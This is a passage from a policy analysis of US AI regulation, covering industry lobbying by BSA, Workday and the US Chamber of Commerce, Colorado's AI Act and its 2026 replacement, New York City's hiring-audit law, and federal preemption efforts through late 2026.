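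BSA was still friendlier to AB 331 than some of its peers. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) and a coalition of companies opposed the bill outright, according to the title of their letter, which SIIA published. A committee held the bill in May 2023 and it died in January 2024, according to FastDemocracy's *AB 331*.

Workday, a BSA member that sells human resources software, promoted a bill of its own. The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*, an early 2024 investigation, compared a confidential Workday draft with bills in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington. All six limited their scope in nearly the same way, to tools that a company had specifically developed and marketed, or modified, to be the "controlling factor" in a consequential decision.

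Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told The Record that this was a loophole that "swallows the entire law". An employer could say a person made the final decision, and without an independent audit it would be hard to prove otherwise. Workday replied that the law should treat decisions differently when an informed human remains in control and accountable. That distinction is reasonable in principle, but a recruiter who looks only at the ten applicants the software ranked highest has had little control over the rejection of the rest.

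The Record's findings are unusually good evidence of influence, because the shared wording is distinctive and some legislators described how they got it. James Maroney, the Connecticut senator behind SB 2, said he considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him their model. Clyde Shavers, a Washington representative, said he had worked with Workday and other technology companies. When Bauer-Kahan introduced a successor to AB 331 in 2024, her press release quoted a Workday lobbyist who was "pleased to have contributed to its development". Workday said it had not lobbied on AI governance in Illinois or Rhode Island, so legislators there may have copied other states. The "controlling factor" test does not appear in BSA's framework, so this evidence shows the influence of Workday, a BSA member, more than that of BSA itself.

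In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) used software to compare 1,804 state and federal bills from January 2023 to April 2025 with three model bills. They called a bill highly similar if it closely matched at least ten sentences of a model. Nine bills were highly similar to Workday's model, including five from 2024 and only one from early 2025. Twelve were highly similar to a model by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a civil rights group.

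The comparison largely confirmed The Record's findings, but Connecticut's SB 2 fell below the threshold. Pham and colleagues used the latest version of each bill, while Maroney was still revising his when The Record wrote about it, which may explain the difference. SB 2 was close to BSA's position on the points BSA cared about most, with impact assessments instead of independent audits and no new right for workers to sue. Connecticut's Senate passed the bill in 2024, but the House did not vote on it.

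In February 2025, BSA welcomed AB 1018, Bauer-Kahan's next attempt in California, and called impact assessments "critical tools" against bias (BSA 2025). By August it opposed the bill (BSA 2025), which would have required third-party audits of private companies' systems. BSA also thought the bill was too broad.

### Colorado's law

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024, SB 24-205, came closest to putting BSA's proposal into law. Developers had to take reasonable care against discrimination and give deployers information about their systems. Deployers had to run risk management programmes and perform impact assessments. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, and it did not require third-party audits. But Colorado's legislators rejected Workday's narrow test and covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in a decision, including some that only assisted a human. The law also had support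 outside industry, as the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, listed it among its examples of pro-worker legislation (CWA (2026)).

Colorado delayed the law until June 2026, then repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, before it took effect, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, describes it as narrower. A deployer must tell people when it uses a covered system to help make a consequential decision. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the system's role in it and how to correct inaccurate data. SB 26-189 applies whenever the system's output has more than a trivial effect on the outcome, a threshold even further from Workday's test.

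*科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) reports that developers must still give deployers information about a system's intended uses, limitations and training data. In discrimination cases under state law, developers and deployers share liability according to fault, but a developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as intended. This partly meets the wishes of Brianna Titone, a co-sponsor of the 2024 law, who had told Bloomberg Government that developers should share liability with the businesses that use their tools (*State Efforts to Regulate AI Hiring Pivot After Trump Pushback*). The new law itself gives individuals no right to sue, and until 2030 companies generally have 60 days to correct a violation.

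Neither Zweifel-Keegan nor 葉 lists an impact assessment among the new law's duties. Colorado therefore seems to have kept the division between developers and deployers but dropped the requirement BSA had been asking for since 2021.

The attorney general was still working on the detailed rules in late October 2026. He had said he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, according to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce. Crenshaw replied that the promise was not binding and asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

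## The US Chamber of Commerce's AI Commission report, March 2023

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2019) consulted more than 50 member companies and drew up ten principles on AI that had much in common with ITI's. The Chamber asked governments to remember that existing laws often covered AI, to match scrutiny to risk, and not to demand access to source code, algorithms or data sets. It wanted industry to lead on accountability through voluntary mechanisms, and governments to avoid a "patchwork" of AI policies below the national level. Four years later, a commission the Chamber had set up went further and recommended that companies be required to assess some of their AI systems.

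### How the commission worked

The Chamber launched the commission in January 2022 under two former members of Congress, the Democrat John Delaney and the Republican Mike Ferguson. Of the ten other commissioners, five worked for companies (Bank of America, IBM, LinkedIn, LiveRamp and Salesforce), three for think tanks and two for universities. None came from a trade union, a consumer group or a civil rights organisation. IBM, Salesforce and LinkedIn's owner, Microsoft, have also belonged to the other two associations.

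Between March and July 2022, the commissioners held hearings in Austin, Cleveland, Palo Alto, London and Washington, and by their count heard more than 87 witnesses. Many worked for companies that make or use AI, but one came from the Teamsters union and one from the American Civil Liberties Union. A union official in Palo Alto said he worried more about algorithms controlling workers than about robots replacing them.

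According to its cover, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Commission on Artificial Intelligence Competitiveness, Inclusion, and Innovation Report and Recommendations* reflects only the commission, which the Chamber called independent. But the Chamber's technology policy arm, the Chamber Technology Engagement Center, answered the commission's requests for information, and more than 30 of the roughly 150 footnotes in the chapter on regulation cite those answers.

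In the same chapter, the commissioners cited one witness, Evangelos Razis, in twelve footnotes, three times as many as any other witness. The footnotes give his name but not his employer. An appendix lists him as a senior manager at Workday, the BSA member that sells hiring software and later promoted its own model bill to state legislators. The commissioners relied on him for the case for risk-based regulation, the contrast between impact assessments and third-party audits, and the division of duties between developers and deployers. Workday had a commercial interest in all three questions. His arguments may still be right, but readers of the chapter would not know that they came from a company its proposals would regulate.

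### The proposed scheme

The commission based its advice on five pillars. "Efficiency" means enforcing existing laws and filling the gaps in them. "Neutrality" means writing laws about how AI is used and what results, rather than about particular techniques. "Proportionality" means risk-based regulation, and "collegiality" means that federal agencies coordinate while each applies its own expertise. "Flexibility" means encouraging soft law and companies' own methods of assessing risk.

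The report adds a good deal to the 2019 principles, mostly in its detailed scheme rather than its pillars. Under the scheme, legislators would first check whether existing law already covers a harm, and they would give agencies more money to enforce that law. The commissioners conceded that enforcement is difficult when nobody outside a company knows how its system reached a decision, so they thought the law had to require some disclosure.

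Companies would next have to carry out impact assessments in the areas of legal rights, safety, freedom, and access to housing, education, employment and health care, to determine whether a particular use was high-risk. The commissioners did not want to class every use in a field such as employment as high-risk, because uses within a field differ so much. They mentioned the argument that AI which directly affects a patient's care is riskier than AI used early in drug research, where clinical trials will test the product later.

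This distinction is sensible, but its effect depends on who draws it. The commission wanted to build on the assessments that organisations already perform for privacy and security, so a company would probably decide for itself whether its product faced the stricter rules. As a partial check, the commissioners suggested that disclosure requirements might let agencies or independent bodies evaluate the assessments. BSA was less open to this, and that same year opposed routine disclosure to a regulator in California.

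The report proposed requiring high-risk uses to meet legal safeguards and disclosure requirements before launch, but it did not specify most of the safeguards. Soft law would cover lower-risk uses. The commission advised against most bans, arguing that other countries would develop the banned uses anyway. It made exceptions for conduct already illegal and for extreme uses like those the EU had proposed to prohibit, such as social scoring.

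The commission declined to recommend compulsory third-party audits "in the absence of an agreed-upon framework or uniform standards". Like BSA later, it thought AI auditing immature, and it warned that without standards a company could look for an auditor whose methods favoured it. That danger is real, but it justifies only waiting for standards, not rejecting audits permanently. The commission did not say how developed the standards would have to be before audits became compulsory.

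### A hiring tool under three sets of rules

Suppose a software company sells a tool that scores job applications, and a shop in New York uses the scores to decide whom to interview. US discrimination law already applies to the shop. In May 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that law in employment, warned employers that they can be liable for disability discrimination even if they bought the tool from a vendor.

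Under the Chamber commission's scheme, the tool would need an impact assessment because it affects access to employment. If the shop rejected low scorers without anyone reading their applications, the assessment should class the use as high-risk, and the safeguards would apply before launch. If a recruiter read every application and treated the score as a hint, the companies might conclude that the risk was lower, in which case mainly soft law would apply. The commissioners also wanted employers to tell applicants about the tool, explain what it measures and let them ask for an alternative, but the scheme would not require an outsider to test it for bias.

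New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires such a test. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year, and the shop must publish a summary of the results. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. If 60% of men and 45% of women score above it, the impact ratio for women is 45 divided by 60, or 0.75. The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex.

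The city set no minimum ratio, so the shop could publish the 0.75 and keep using the tool, though a rejected applicant might cite the figure in a discrimination case. The shop must give applicants at least ten business days' notice and tell them how to request an alternative, but it does not have to provide one. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

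The law's biggest weakness is its scope. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if an employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives equal weight to the score and a recruiter's notes is not covered. This test is close to the "controlling factor" test that Workday later promoted in the states. After enforcement began in July 2023, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them.

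The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists recruitment as a high-risk use and places most of the obligations on the vendor. The vendor must manage the tool's risks, examine its data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Before selling the tool, the vendor must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the tool meets these requirements, and register it in an EU database. An employer in the EU would have to follow the vendor's instructions, assign someone to oversee the tool and monitor how it works.

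The Chamber's commissioners considered the categories in the EU's 2021 draft too broad. The final Act partly meets their objection by exempting listed uses that pose no significant risk, such as narrow procedural tasks, though a tool that profiles applicants to score them would not qualify. On audits, the Act is closer to the commission's position than to New York's, because the vendor of a hiring tool can carry out the conformity assessment itself.

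### Regulation or an alternative to it

The report surprised people who knew the Chamber as an opponent of regulation. Inquirer's *U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls for AI regulation* (2023) described it as a departure from the group's usual stance. The Hill's *US Chamber commission says AI regulation should be ‘top priority’ for Congress* quoted the commission's warning that a "failure to regulate AI will harm the economy".

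Yet the commissioners wrote that policymakers could support industry frameworks "as an alternative to rulemaking" in specific areas, which would reduce the risk of "onerous" rules. In their chapter on competitiveness, they recommended the light-touch approach that the United States had taken to the internet. They cited an article by one of the commissioners, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

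Most of this can be reconciled if binding rules apply to high-risk uses and industry frameworks to the rest. But the commissioners did not limit the passage on alternatives to low-risk uses, and their reason for it, that industry organisations best understand the risks in their own fields, would apply equally to high-risk ones. Perhaps twelve people with different views agreed on a text that accommodated them all. As a result, a legislator who wants compulsory impact assessments and a lobbyist who wants no new rules can both quote the report accurately.

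In its press release, *U.S. Chamber's AI Commission Report Highlights the Promise of AI* (2023), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce changed the commission's "failure to regulate" to "failure to smartly regulate".

The commissioners used BSA's framework as their main example of good industry practice on bias. They praised its internal reviews, staff training and record-keeping, and wrote that frameworks such as BSA's "should be emulated". They presented it as a set of best practices and did not mention that BSA had published it alongside a call for legislation.

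Thierer reviewed the report favourably in R Street Institute's *U.S. Chamber AI Commission Report Offers Constructive Path Forward*. He argued that detailed statutes soon become outdated because digital products now change within weeks or months, and that policymakers should be humble about their ability to predict what comes next. He preferred guidance that agencies can revise like software, as NIST planned to do with its framework, backed by existing law, the courts and "potentially some targeted new policies". This is a good argument against writing technical requirements into a statute, but a weaker one against a general duty to assess hiring tools, because that duty need not change whenever the technology does. Thierer did not mention the compulsory impact assessments or the safeguards before launch, although these were the report's clearest departures from the Chamber's 2019 principles.

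Civil society groups had a more basic objection, that risk-based schemes fail to address broad and grave risks to fundamental rights. The commissioners recorded this objection but did not really answer it. The groups wanted whoever develops or deploys a system to prove first that it does not violate anyone's rights. In the hiring example, the vendor would have to show that its tool does not discriminate before anyone used it, whatever its risk category. Some human rights advocates also wanted independent assessments to decide the category, a proposal that appears only in a footnote. This would have stopped companies from classifying their own products, but it would have needed qualified assessors, who the commission thought were lacking.

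The commissioners also gave the union official's concern little attention in the binding part of the scheme. They were specific about access to jobs but much less so about software that manages people after they are hired. For that software, they mainly suggested that workers keep their autonomy and understand the systems they use well enough to oversee them.

### How the Chamber used the report

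On 15 May 2023, Quaadman, who led the Chamber's technology centre, sent the full report with a letter to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee for its hearing on AI oversight (Quaadman, 2023). In the letter, he described the report as a risk-based approach to using existing law, with a way to address gaps, but did not mention compulsory impact assessments. Christina Montgomery of IBM, one of the commissioners, testified at the hearing on 16 May alongside Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.

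He hoped the findings would become "pillars for future legislative and regulatory action". The report officially represented only the commission's views, so the Chamber could cite it as bipartisan expertise without being committed to any of its recommendations.

The Chamber was more hostile to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022. The Blueprint has five nonbinding principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. In its press release for the commission's report, the Chamber repeated its criticism that the Blueprint would hamper American competitiveness and that its definitions would subject basic computing to oversight. The Blueprint did define automated systems very broadly, but it applied its principles only to systems that could meaningfully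 affect people's rights, opportunities or access to important services. The commissioners, however, drew on the Blueprint for their recommendation on notice and explanation.

In October 2023, President Biden ordered agencies to act on AI risks and required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. The Chamber called the executive order a step towards a risk-based framework but objected that its short, overlapping deadlines would leave too little time for outside comment. It also warned the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau not to treat the order as permission to do as they pleased. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

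The Chamber's approach to state laws has been more consistent. It opposed a patchwork of state laws in 2019, and in 2026 it was still asking Colorado to give companies more time to comply with the state's replacement AI law. The commissioners also complained of an "uneven patchwork" of state and local rules. But in their recommendations on regulation, they did not ask Congress to override those rules, and they suggested that Congress learn from New York City's experience.

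### Preemption from 2025 to late 2026

States continued to pass AI laws. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of one state AI law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities, for ten years, from enforcing most laws regulating AI. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. On 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

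The Chamber supported the moratorium, which would have ended the patchwork of state rules without imposing new federal duties on companies. In 2018, ITI had asked for a federal privacy law to replace state ones. A moratorium alone would have blocked state assessment requirements without creating the federal one BSA wanted. All three associations had reasons to want national rules, but the moratorium fitted the Chamber's stated position best.

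After the Senate vote, the Trump administration tried to limit state AI laws without a federal statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main attempts. An executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC asked for comment on a proposed statement that federal law overrides laws like Colorado's 2024 AI Act where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme.

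EPIC, the privacy group, replied that the president cannot eliminate state laws and that the FTC has no authority to preempt them. The executive order does not itself override any state law, but lawsuits and the loss of funds can still pressure a legislature. Colorado replaced its act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges by the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Given the timing, the lawsuits may have influenced that decision, but Colorado had already delayed the act once, before the executive order.

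The leading bill in Congress came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft of June 2026 would have preempted state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

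The bill, now called the FRONTIER Act, is much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing or incident reporting. States could still regulate deployers and enforce their general laws. New York City could therefore probably still require audits from employers that use hiring tools, but a state might not be able to require an audit from the tool's developer.

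On 19 November 2026 Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would let state laws stand if they were more protective than the federal one. Companies that want a single national rule would find this a poor substitute, because any state could still exceed the federal standard. As of early December, Congress had not enacted the bill, and Democrats were set to control both chambers from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026).
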